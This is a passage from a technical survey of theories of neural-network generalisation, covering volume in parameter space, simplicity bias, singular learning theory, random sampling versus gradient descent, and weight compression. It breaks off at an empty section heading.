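A network with two inputs, ten hidden units, one output and no added constants has 30 weights, because each hidden unit has two incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If every weight must be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3³⁰ possible settings, about 206 trillion. Some functions need only two of the hidden units. The network can compute such a function with the weights of those two units fixed and the outgoing weights of the other eight set to zero. The other eight units then contribute nothing, whatever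 their 16 incoming weights are, so at least 3¹⁶ settings, about 43 million, compute the same function. A function that needs five units leaves only ten weights free, which gives 3¹⁰ settings, or 59,049, so by this count the simpler function has 729 times as many.

This count assumes that particular hidden units compute the function, but hidden units can swap places. Two different units can occupy the ten places in 90 ways and five different units in 30,240 ways, which cuts the ratio from 729 to about 2. Counting settings in which unneeded units cancel each other out would change the ratio again. With more inputs, the effect of the free weights far outweighs the effect of swapping. At 100 inputs per unit, the three extra idle units have 300 free incoming weights, which multiplies the number of settings by 3³⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³.

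### Probability and program length

The number of hidden units is a crude measure of simplicity. A more general one is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A function with seven yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output amounts to a list of 128 answers, one for each combination of inputs. A short loop can print the list if every answer is "no", but if the answers were decided by coin tosses, usually no program is much shorter than the list.

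Random programs are more likely to produce objects with a small K, for the same reason that random weights are more likely to produce functions with idle units. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, describe a computer that reads a string of random bits only as far as the first "END" marker. If the string has 100 bits, an object whose description takes 20 bits, including the marker, leaves 80 bits that can take any value, so about one string in a million produces it. For an object that needs 60 bits, about one string in 2⁶⁰ does. The bias comes from the unused bits. If the computer instead picked at random from a list containing every valid description once, with nothing after the marker, all descriptions would be equally likely.

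A neural network is not a general-purpose computer, but *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker result for a wide class of maps. Let P(x) be the share of a map's inputs that produce the output x. Anyone who knows the map can run it on every input and list each output with its share. As with the labels in the first section, a suitable code then gives x a code word of about −log₂ P(x) bits. The map and the code word are enough to rebuild x. So if the map has a short description, K(x) can exceed −log₂ P(x) by at most a small constant, and an output with a large share must have a small K.

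Nobody can compute K exactly in general. To be certain that a string has no shorter program, one would have to know what every shorter program prints, and no method can tell for all programs whether they will ever stop. Researchers therefore use a stand-in, usually the Lempel–Ziv measure, which counts the distinct patterns in a string and is related to the method behind zip files. For a network's functions f, the bound becomes

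P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the largest probability that a function can have.

The derivation requires the map to be simple and non-linear, with many outputs and far more inputs than outputs. The map must also not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π, which have a short program but look incompressible. Dingle and colleagues found that the bound held well in several systems, including the map from RNA sequences to the shapes they fold into. They also built a map that is not simple, which multiplies a list of 32 bits by a fixed table of random 1s and −1s and records the sign of each result. Some of its outputs are much more common than others, but the common outputs are not the simple ones, because the table contains over a thousand random choices. According to *Exploring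 Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, it is still an open question which systems show simplicity bias.

The formula is also only an upper limit. It implies that complex functions can't be common, but it allows simple ones to be rare. It would hold even if all functions were equally likely, so whether networks are biased has to be measured. Valle Pérez and colleagues took a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, drew up to ten billion random parameter settings, and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, and all the common ones had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. If all 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸) were equally likely, the sample would almost certainly have contained no repeats. By extrapolation, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

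### How strong the bias has to be

Even if each simple function is far more likely than each complex one, a random network can still be more likely to compute a complex function, because there are so many more of them. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If a function's probability halves with each extra bit of complexity, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability instead falls only by a factor of √2 per bit, the total at K = 100 is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times the total at K = 20, and nearly every random network computes a complex function.

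In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether the strength of the bias toward simple functions matters by weakening it. They used networks with tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped curve in place of the ReLU, because larger random weights make these networks less biased. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions together had most of the probability. They then trained networks with each setting, using a variant of SGD, until the networks fitted 64 of the 128 possible inputs. On the other 64, the less biased networks did much worse when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was complex.

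Changing the starting weights also changes the path of training, so the difference might have come from SGD. Mingard and colleagues addressed this with a calculation that involves no gradient descent. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by an estimate of how likely functions at that level are to fit the data. The result predicted the complexity of the trained networks well. They do not rule out that SGD adds useful biases of its own.

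### From counting to a guarantee

Buzaglo and colleagues turned the count of free weights into a theorem about new data. They analysed Guess and Check, a method that draws random settings until one classifies every training example correctly. It is hopelessly slow for any large network, but it has no preference among the settings that fit. The theorem assumes that some small network, the teacher, gives the right label for every input. Let p be the probability that one random setting of the large network computes the teacher's function. If there are at least

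(log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

training examples, then with probability 1 − δ the sampled network is wrong on less than a fraction ε of new inputs.

Guess and Check needs about 1/p draws to hit a copy of the teacher, and it stops by then because a copy would fit the data. It therefore chooses from about 1/p networks, all of which it could have drawn before seeing any data. A network that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). Once e^(−εn) is well below p, probably none of the networks drawn is that inaccurate and still fits the data.

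For example, suppose the network has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and weights of −1, 0 or 1, and the teacher has five hidden units. The large network has 101,000 weights, but a copy of the teacher fixes only 1,500 of them: 500 incoming weights for the five units and all 1,000 outgoing weights. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 16,600 examples are enough. The standard bound, which counts all the weights, would require 1.1 million.

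Widening the network still adds constraints, since each additional hidden unit has an outgoing weight that must be zero. Deeper networks add more constraints per unit, because an unneeded unit must have zero weights to every needed unit in the next layer. But many practical networks multiply each unit's input by an adjustable scale, and setting that one scale to zero switches the unit off.

It is unclear whether real data have a small enough teacher. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for the bound to explain the error of ResNet-50, an image network, which is about 25% on ImageNet. A network with a twentieth of the channels in each layer, about 159,000 parameters in all, would have to classify the images perfectly, which would be difficult for such a small network. The theorem extends to imperfect teachers, but the number of examples needed then grows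 with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

### Continuous weights and wrong labels

This count doesn't work for continuous weights, because a random real number has no chance of being exactly zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, avoid this problem for ReLU networks of any depth. They place a small network that computes the true function inside a larger one whose weights can lie anywhere between −M and M. Each copied weight may vary within a narrow interval. Each extra unit gets a strongly negative constant and only small weights from the copied units, so its total input is always negative and the ReLU outputs exactly zero. Its outgoing weights can then take any value. These settings form a region of positive volume, and they all compute nearly the same function.

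Madhow and Wang then consider a network drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit the training data. With high probability, its error is at most of the order of

wdWD / n.

Here w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of training examples. The error is the probability that the output for a new input misses the true value by more than a chosen tolerance. The expression leaves out logarithms and factors for the numbers of inputs and outputs.

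The construction confines roughly wWD weights to narrow intervals, since the w copied units in each of D layers connect to all W units of the next. The bound also includes the factor d because small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer, so a deeper small network may need much narrower intervals. If w = 5, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, then wdWD is 150,000, while the large network has about nine million parameters. The bound grows in proportion to W, while the number of parameters grows roughly with its square.

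A second theorem covers the case where an adversary changes m of the n training labels by a limited amount and the sampled network has to fit those too. The network's error relative to the true function is still at most of the order of W(wD + m)d / n, provided that the large network has some spare width and a wide enough range of weights. The proof adds a part to the small network that produces a narrow spike at each wrong example and barely changes the output elsewhere. This shows that a network can memorise some errors and still learn the underlying rule. The guarantee is weak when a fixed share of the labels is wrong, because the bound then never falls below about W times that share, however large n is. With 1% wrong labels and a width of 100, the bound allows an error of 100%.

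### Where random sampling fails

These bounds weaken as the large network gets wider, and in at least one kind of network, random sampling does fail when the width is large. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, the problem from the previous section of recovering a low-rank table stored as a product of matrices. Here, the width is the inner dimension of the product and the depth is the number of matrices.

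Each entry in a product of two wide random matrices is a sum of many small random terms. As the width grows, the entries behave more and more like independent draws from a bell curve, where knowing some doesn't help predict the others. Guess and Check can keep drawing until the known entries fit, but the missing entries stay as random as before. Alexander and colleagues proved that its chance of a good result approaches that of a single blind draw. With Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. The proof covers networks without a non-linearity and those with tanh or similar functions. Gradient descent does better. For two layers without a non-linearity, an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues guarantees that it comes close to the true table at any width, given a small random start and suitable measurements.

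Depth has the opposite effect. In a product of many random matrices, the strongest pattern outgrows the rest, so the resulting table is close to rank one. If the true table also has rank one, Guess and Check tends to find it, and its probability of failure falls at least as fast as one over the depth. The proof assumes a linear network and rescales the product to a fixed size. In experiments on five-by-five tables of rank one with 15 measurements, Guess and Check got worse with width and better with depth. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh networks.

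The width theorem is consistent with the guarantees for sampling, because those require more training examples as the network widens, whereas Alexander and colleagues keep the number of measurements fixed. They also fix how closely a sample has to fit, and they note that a stricter tolerance at each width might allow Guess and Check to generalise. Still, the result makes it harder to explain generalisation by volume alone, since trained networks often improve as they get wider and random sampling does not in this case.

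### Volume near a minimum

Another way to measure volume is to stay near one minimum and see how quickly the low-loss region shrinks as the required loss falls. This is the starting point of singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains,

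V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, c is a constant and m is a whole number that usually matters much less than λ.

The losses w₁² + w₂² and w₁²·w₂² both have two parameters but differ in λ. For the first, the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The second is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a cross. Within the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the cross has area 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), which gives λ = ½ and m = 2. Apart from a factor of two, the second loss is that of the two-parameter network abx from the first section with a target of 0 instead of 2.

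| ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²·w₂² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 | 714 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 | about 10,000 |

If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2. Flat directions make λ smaller, so it can be far below d/2 in a network with millions of parameters. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that a simple solution in this theory is one with a small λ, whatever its number of parameters. λ also avoids the problem that rescaling causes for sharpness. Replacing w₁² + w₂² with 100w₁² + w₂² makes the minimum a hundred times as sharp and shrinks the area to a tenth, but the area is still proportional to ε, so λ remains 1.

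Bayesian learning starts from a spread of probability over all settings and reweights it according to the data. With n examples and an average loss L, each setting's weight is multiplied by e^(−nL). Differences in loss much smaller than 1/n hardly change the weight, so the volume that counts around a minimum is about V(1/n), or n^(−λ) if m = 1. The region's total weight is therefore roughly e^(−nL)·n^(−λ), where L is now the loss at the minimum. Taking the negative logarithm gives

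nL + λ log n,

and Bayesian learning favours the region where this sum is smallest.

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50. With n = 1,000 examples, the sums n × loss + λ log n are 179 and 445, so the simpler region is favored despite its higher loss. With 100,000 examples, they are about 11,115 and 10,576, so the more accurate region is favored. The preference switches at about 43,000 examples. If two regions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ is favored. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection. The learning coefficient λ also controls performance on new data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that the expected Bayesian error exceeds the best possible by about λ/n.

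### The gap between random draws and gradient descent

Gradient descent does not draw parameter settings at random, either uniformly or with Bayesian weighting. Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the settings with zero training error almost uniformly. This assumption can fail. In the previous section's model with squared weights, the size of the starting values determined which solution gradient descent reached, although the volume around each solution was the same in every run.

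Researchers disagree about how much of singular learning theory carries over to SGD. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out that there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to prefer the solutions that Bayesian learning prefers. *Math for AI safety* is more optimistic and cites Khan and Rue, who derived SGD and many other optimisers as approximations of a single Bayesian rule. Gradient descent with suitable random noise added to every step samples parameter settings approximately according to their Bayesian weights. Researchers use this noisy version to estimate λ around a trained network, adding a penalty that keeps the samples close to the network, as in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026). The estimate describes the region SGD has reached but does not explain why SGD went there. According to *Stagewise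 Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to the stages of SGD training remains a conjecture.

The counting theorems also don't show that gradient descent avoids solutions that generalise badly. In the example with 1,000 hidden units, almost certainly fewer than one in 10⁹⁷ of the parameter settings that fit 30,000 training examples would have an error above 10%. Buzaglo and colleagues infer that an algorithm that generalises badly must have a considerable chance of landing in this tiny set, but they leave open when practical training methods do. A small volume doesn't by itself stop gradient descent from reaching a solution. On a linear classifier, for example, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction, which takes up no volume.

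## Experiments that replace gradient descent with random sampling

Researchers can estimate how much gradient descent contributes to generalisation by drawing networks at random from those that fit the training data and testing them on new data. If these networks do as well as those trained by gradient descent, the architecture and the data are enough to explain why networks generalise. If they do worse, the gap shows how much the optimiser adds.

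### Guess and Check on a few images

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues replaced gradient descent with Guess and Check, the method from the previous section. They compared randomly sampled and trained networks at the same training loss, after dividing out the overall size of the weights, and found similar accuracy on new images. They therefore proposed the volume hypothesis and argued that SGD's bias was secondary.

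Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match to the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used for SGD. Guess and Check is slow, since coin tosses would label 32 images correctly only about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so Peleg and Hein used only two categories and at most 32 training examples. In one comparison, each method produced 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly told handwritten 0s from 7s in all 16 training images. The randomly drawn networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images. The SGD networks averaged 83.6% when their starting weights came from the range −1 to 1, as in the earlier study, but 96.3% with the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use.

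Large starting weights make SGD stall too early. In a five-layer ReLU network with no biases, making every weight five times as large multiplies the output scores by 5⁵, or 3,125. As soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, the scores are so large that the loss and its gradient are almost zero, so the decision boundary stays close to some of the images. Random sampling avoids this problem because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change which one is highest.

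Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted the training images, but SGD nearly always improved their accuracy on new ones. So in this experiment, the most accurate networks take up only a small part of the space of networks that fit. Still, random sampling improved on chance accuracy by about 70% as much as SGD with a good starting point did, and none of that improvement can come from gradient descent.

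Widening the networks improved SGD but barely changed Guess and Check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made Guess and Check worse and made SGD either worse or no better, which suggests that the architecture causes the harm. They do not expect depth to hurt when there is more data, since deep networks often do well there. Depth had helped random sampling in matrix factorisation, but the correct answer there was a rank-one matrix, which suits products of many matrices.

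### Counting networks with a random walk

Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2026 with far more training data. They used techniques from molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving atoms, to estimate how much of parameter space has each combination of training loss and performance on new data. In many of their models, networks that did at least as well on new data as carefully trained ones filled most of the space with low training loss. In one case this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

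Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. To test this, they needed a method that could handle ten categories and several hundred examples. Guess and Check was impractical because random answers would label 600 images correctly only once in 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts. They used networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, so volume can be measured by counting networks. Their base model has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and 75,958 weights, which gives 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks.

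They estimated the counts with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy. It sorts all networks into cells by the number of training images they classify correctly, A, and the number of test images, Q. The goal is g(A, Q), the number of networks in each cell. At first the program assumes that all cells are equally large. It holds one network at a time, and at each step it considers flipping the signs of a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine. If the change would move the network to the cell (A′, Q′), the program accepts it with probability

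min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)).

The program then multiplies the estimate for the network's current cell by a factor f, whether or not the network has moved. This factor starts at about 2.718.

If one cell holds 1,000 times as many networks as its neighbour, the walk spends about 1,000 times as long there while the two estimates are equal. But every visit raises that cell's estimate, which makes the cell easier to leave and harder to enter. The visits even out only when its estimate is 1,000 times its neighbour's, which is the true ratio. Whenever the visits are roughly even, the program replaces f with its square root to make later corrections finer. It stops after about 17 rounds.

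To save time, Pakman and colleagues counted only networks that misclassify at most five training images and whose test accuracy falls within a ten-point range around the peak. They ran several walks in parallel in overlapping parts of this range, and the walks sometimes exchanged networks. The longest run still took 645 hours. The number of networks that fit every training image falls so fast away from the peak that one drawn at random would almost certainly have a test accuracy near the peak. They therefore use the accuracy at the peak as the score for random sampling.

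For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, a method that keeps a real-valued copy of each weight, runs the network with the signs of these copies, and applies the gradient steps to the copies themselves. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for random sampling and full-batch gradient descent (GD) with 30, 300 and 600 training examples.

| Images and network | Random, 30 | GD, 30 | Random, 300 | GD, 300 | Random, 600 | GD, 600 |
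|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 72.9 | 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 68.7 | 84.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 | 53.6 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 65.6 | 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 68.1 | 79.6 |

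In every row the gap is much smaller with 600 examples than with 30. For the base model on MNIST (handwritten digits), it falls from 30.2 points to 13.5. But for the deeper network on MNIST, the gap widens from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. Mini-batch training gave smaller gaps, though in three of its six rows the gap also widened slightly between 300 and 600 examples. Full-batch training beat mini-batch training on average in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so mini-batch noise can't be the source of gradient descent's advantage here.

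These results narrow the dispute by showing that random sampling does badly with very little data, as Peleg and Hein found, but gets closer to gradient descent as data are added, which agrees in direction with Yang and colleagues' result. Pakman and colleagues also found that the peak gets sharper with more data, so the networks that fit become more alike in accuracy.

It is unclear whether the gap between random sampling and gradient descent would close. The difference in accuracy must narrow as both methods approach 100%, so it helps to compare their errors. On MNIST with the base model, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The full MNIST training set has 60,000 images, a hundred times as many as the largest set here, and practical networks have continuous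 weights and often thousands of times more weights than the networks tested here. Madhow and Wang's theorem covers continuous weights, but its guarantee is informative only when the training set is large relative to the network's width. The effect of width is also unsettled, since random sampling did better with the wider network in five of the six comparisons in the table, but Peleg and Hein saw almost no effect.

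### Weakening the bias towards simplicity

How well the networks in a region of parameter space generalise also depends on the rule behind the data. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. In their view, networks in large regions compute simple functions, which generalise well when the true rule is simple. If they are right, random sampling should fail when the architecture lacks this bias.

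An earlier study by Mingard and colleagues (2021) compared the probability that SGD ends at a given function with the probability that a random network computes that function, given that the network fits the training data. The two probabilities roughly agreed for many architectures and datasets, according to *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the first version of their 2025 paper. Peleg and Hein object that the 2021 comparison relied on an approximation for infinitely wide networks.

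Mingard and colleagues showed that tanh networks with a weaker bias toward simplicity do worse on simple yes-or-no functions. They also tested the effect of discarding every solution above a complexity cap. Raising the cap steadily increased the error of a learner that picks uniformly among all functions that fit the data. Raising it above the complexity of the true function made little difference to the strongly biased network, which rarely ended at complex solutions even when they were allowed.

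Mingard and colleagues saw the same pattern on images. Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images made more errors on new images when the networks had more layers or larger starting weights, both of which weaken the bias toward simple functions. On MNIST, the difference in errors shrank when a quarter or half of the training labels were wrong, which makes the target more complex. But larger starting weights also change how SGD trains, as Peleg and Hein's experiment shows. For the yes-or-no functions, Mingard and colleagues could check their explanation with a calculation that doesn't involve SGD. The image networks were too large for that calculation, so the image results are weaker evidence.

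Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, separated the effects of architecture from those of training by studying networks with random weights. They evaluated each network on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern, for example by how much of it consists of high-frequency waves. ReLU networks produced simple patterns at any depth and with weights of any size. With tanh or sine units, the patterns became much more complex as depth or weight size grew. Width made no difference, but skip connections and layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in a layer, tended to make the patterns simpler, and multiplying activations together tended to make them more complex.

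They also built a network without a bias towards low frequencies. It adds up waves of all frequencies, and its weights set the strength of each wave, so random weights produce something like white noise. They could not reproduce Chiang and colleagues' result with this architecture, although they had reproduced it with a different loss function. Gradient descent could also train the network, but the trained network was practically useless on new data. In this case, both methods depended on the architecture to generalise.

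A preference for simple functions can also stop a network from generalising. Teney and colleagues trained networks to answer a yes-or-no question about the remainder of a sum after division by 10, 7 or 4. ReLU networks could fit the training examples in all three versions but generalised only when the divisor was 10, where the answer changes least often. Some networks with other units solved all three after the researchers tuned them towards more complex functions. Most of these experiments used small networks, but untrained GPT-2 models also produced repetitive, compressible text, and changing their units shifted the text's complexity much as it had shifted the complexity of the small networks' functions.

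### Measuring the space around one network

Nobody can count all the networks that fit a large dataset, but Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of the region around a single trained network in which behaviour stays nearly the same. They start at the trained weights, pick a random direction and find the distance r at which the network's behaviour has changed by a set amount. They measure the change by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two networks assign to each possible answer. For a network with n weights, the region's volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions.

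The exponent n makes this average extremely hard to estimate. In a network with 3.4 million parameters, a direction in which the boundary is 1% farther away counts about 10^14,700 times as much. The longest distance in the sample therefore determines the estimate, and the sample usually misses much longer ones. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the rest has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But in almost every random direction, the ellipsoid's boundary is only about 1.4 from its center, so the estimated volume is more than 10^849 times too small.

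Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the unequal sampling. They use Adam's running average of squared slopes to identify directions that are likely to be flat. The resulting estimate is still usually too small. A large overestimate is very unlikely, so when two estimates for the same network differ, the larger is almost certainly more accurate.

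The volume may also be infinite, for example when a pixel is blank in every test image and the weights attached to it can take any value. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this by weighting each setting by its probability under the random starting distribution, so the volume becomes the probability that a random start lands in the region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at about one in 10^360,000,000. A code based on that estimate would use about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits in a plain file, so the absolute probability is a poor guide to the network's shortest description.

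Comparisons between networks are more useful. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image network normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted the training data but generalised worse, and its estimated volume was smaller, as the volume hypothesis predicts. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

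*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) examines the effect of adding correct training data. It compares a network trained on 60 MNIST images with one trained on all 60,000. Both fit the 60 images, so both lie in low-loss regions of the loss landscape that those images define. The first network's region was much larger, but that network reached only about 67.5% accuracy on the test set, against 97.7% for the second. Small datasets may therefore produce mediocre networks because the better solutions occupy much less volume. The result also means that, for a given training set, a larger and flatter region can contain a worse network.

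More data shrinks almost all regions and eliminates those that fit the new examples poorly. In the MNIST networks, the longest radius around the solution that training found was roughly proportional to the size of the dataset to the power of −0.18, so ten times as much data cut it by about a third. For image datasets, the network that training found always had a larger region than networks trained on more data. In arithmetic modulo 97 and a task with points arranged in spirals, its region was sometimes smaller. Fan and colleagues reply that many small regions may together have a large volume, but their method measures one region at a time, so it can't test this.

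The method follows straight lines from the trained network, so it also misses any part of the region that such a line can't reach without leaving the region. Rescaling two layers against each other can change the estimate, as it can change sharpness. Fan and colleagues argue that the differences they measured on images are far larger than such errors, but on the two other tasks, the differences were no larger than those between repeated runs.

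Even an exact volume would not reveal how likely training is to end in a region. For two low-loss regions A and B, Scherlis and Belrose write the ratio of these probabilities as

P(A) / P(B) = [V(A) / V(B)] × [ρ(A) / ρ(B)],

where V is the volume and ρ is the average density with which training places networks in the region, relative to the starting distribution. The volume hypothesis holds if the first ratio matters more than the second. The methods described here estimate only the first.

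### Random search near pretrained weights

Random search works much better near the weights of a network that gradient descent has trained. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random numbers to all the weights of pretrained Qwen2.5 language models and measured how often this improved their scores on particular tasks. The share of changes that helped by a given margin rose steadily as model size increased from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. Most of the altered models were specialists, so a change that helped with arithmetic might hurt chemistry. This specialisation also grew with model size.

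Gan and Isola turned the finding into a method called RandOpt. It creates up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and answers each new question by a vote among them. With the same training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning and evolution strategies, but every answer requires running 50 models. They attribute part of the gain to better formatting of the answers rather than better reasoning, and say the same of some of the methods they compared it with.

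A toy experiment indicates that random sampling depends on pretraining. Researchers trained a small network to continue curves and then tried 1,000 random changes to its weights. After training on many kinds of curve, the changes produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line well. Without pretraining, the same kind of change had almost no effect on the output.

The gains may not depend on the space of weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced them and then altered less and less of the model. Changing a single block of layers recovered much of the improvement. The final version left all the weights unchanged and altered only the scores that a language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) before choosing the next one. Each copy of the model adds its own fixed set of random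 numbers to these scores, so it consistently favors some tokens over others. Selection and voting work as before.

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3% with 1,000 candidates. Random changes to the weights reached 74.7% with 1,000 candidates and 80.7% with 5,000. In a broader comparison with 5,000 candidates each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from varied answers, selection and voting. For strong models, voting over several ordinary answers was often about as good, but weaker models also needed the selection step. There may still be many specialists near the pretrained weights, but RandOpt's scores are not good evidence for them.

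Small learned changes can have large effects too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, froze 18 language models and trained only one vector per layer, which the model adds to its activations for every input. Average accuracy over 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as with LoRA, a standard method that trains small changes to the weight matrices. If such a simple adjustment is enough, gradient descent had already produced most of the ability during pretraining. The success of random search near pretrained weights is therefore weak evidence that it could replace gradient descent from the start.

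## How far trained networks can be compressed

Codes designed for compression use far fewer bits than the 39 per parameter implied by the volume estimate for Pythia 31M. The shortest code so far describes a language model in about one bit per parameter by recording the course of training instead of the finished weights.

### The two-part code

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the same 1,000 images, and the sender wants to transmit a yes-or-no label for each one. Without a model this takes 1,000 bits. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a model and then uses its predictions to code the labels. The total length for a model H and data x is

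L(H) − log₂ P(x | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the model and P(x | H) is the probability that the model gives to the data. According to the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one with the smallest total.

If a rule is right 90% of the time and its probabilities match that accuracy, encoding each label takes 0.469 bits on average. At 99% accuracy, it takes 0.081 bits. The table compares two such rules with having no model and with a "model" that lists every label.

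| Model | Bits for the model | Accuracy | Total for 100 labels | Total for 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Simple rule | 30 | 90% | 77 | 499 |
| Complex rule | 200 | 99% | 208 | 281 |
| List of labels | 1 per label | 100% | 100 | 1,000 |

The complex rule takes 170 more bits to describe than the simple one but needs fewer bits to encode the labels. These savings reach 170 bits at about 438 labels, so the simple rule gives the shorter total description for 100 labels and the complex rule does for 1,000.

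The totals, like any description length, depend on the chosen code. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) prove that some two-part codes are universal, meaning that on any dataset their best total exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant. The constant matters less as the data become more complex, but it can be large relative to the total for a dataset of ordinary size.

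### Shortening the list of weights

The obvious way to shorten a network's description is to compress its file of weights. Pruning removes the weights that contribute least to the network's predictions, and often only a small fraction needs to be kept. If a network has a million weights and pruning keeps 100,000, recording which ones were kept takes about 469,000 bits, and storing their values at 4 bits each takes another 400,000. The total is less than 0.9 bits per original weight, compared with 32 in the uncompressed file.

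Low-rank methods replace a large table of weights with a product of two thin ones. At rank 10, this reduces a 1,000 by 1,000 table from a million entries to 20,000. Quantisation keeps every weight but rounds it, so at 4 bits each weight can take only 16 values. According to *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), the best quantisation methods use the curvature of the loss to decide how to round, and reach 4 bits or fewer with little drop in performance.

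All this is good evidence that most of the digits in an ordinary file of weights are unnecessary. But the compressed lengths are only upper limits on how much a network has learned, and they can be far too high. Suppose someone trains a network with billions of parameters on just a few examples. The training program, the random seed and the examples are enough to rebuild it, and together they might fill a few kilobytes. Yet its weights will typically be neither sparse nor low-rank, and rounding can't go below one bit per weight, so quantisation still gives a code of billions of bits. At a fixed precision, doubling the number of weights doubles the length of the code, whatever the network has learned. This is still true after pruning a fixed share of the weights, and low-rank factors also grow as the weight matrices get wider.

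### The area under the loss curve

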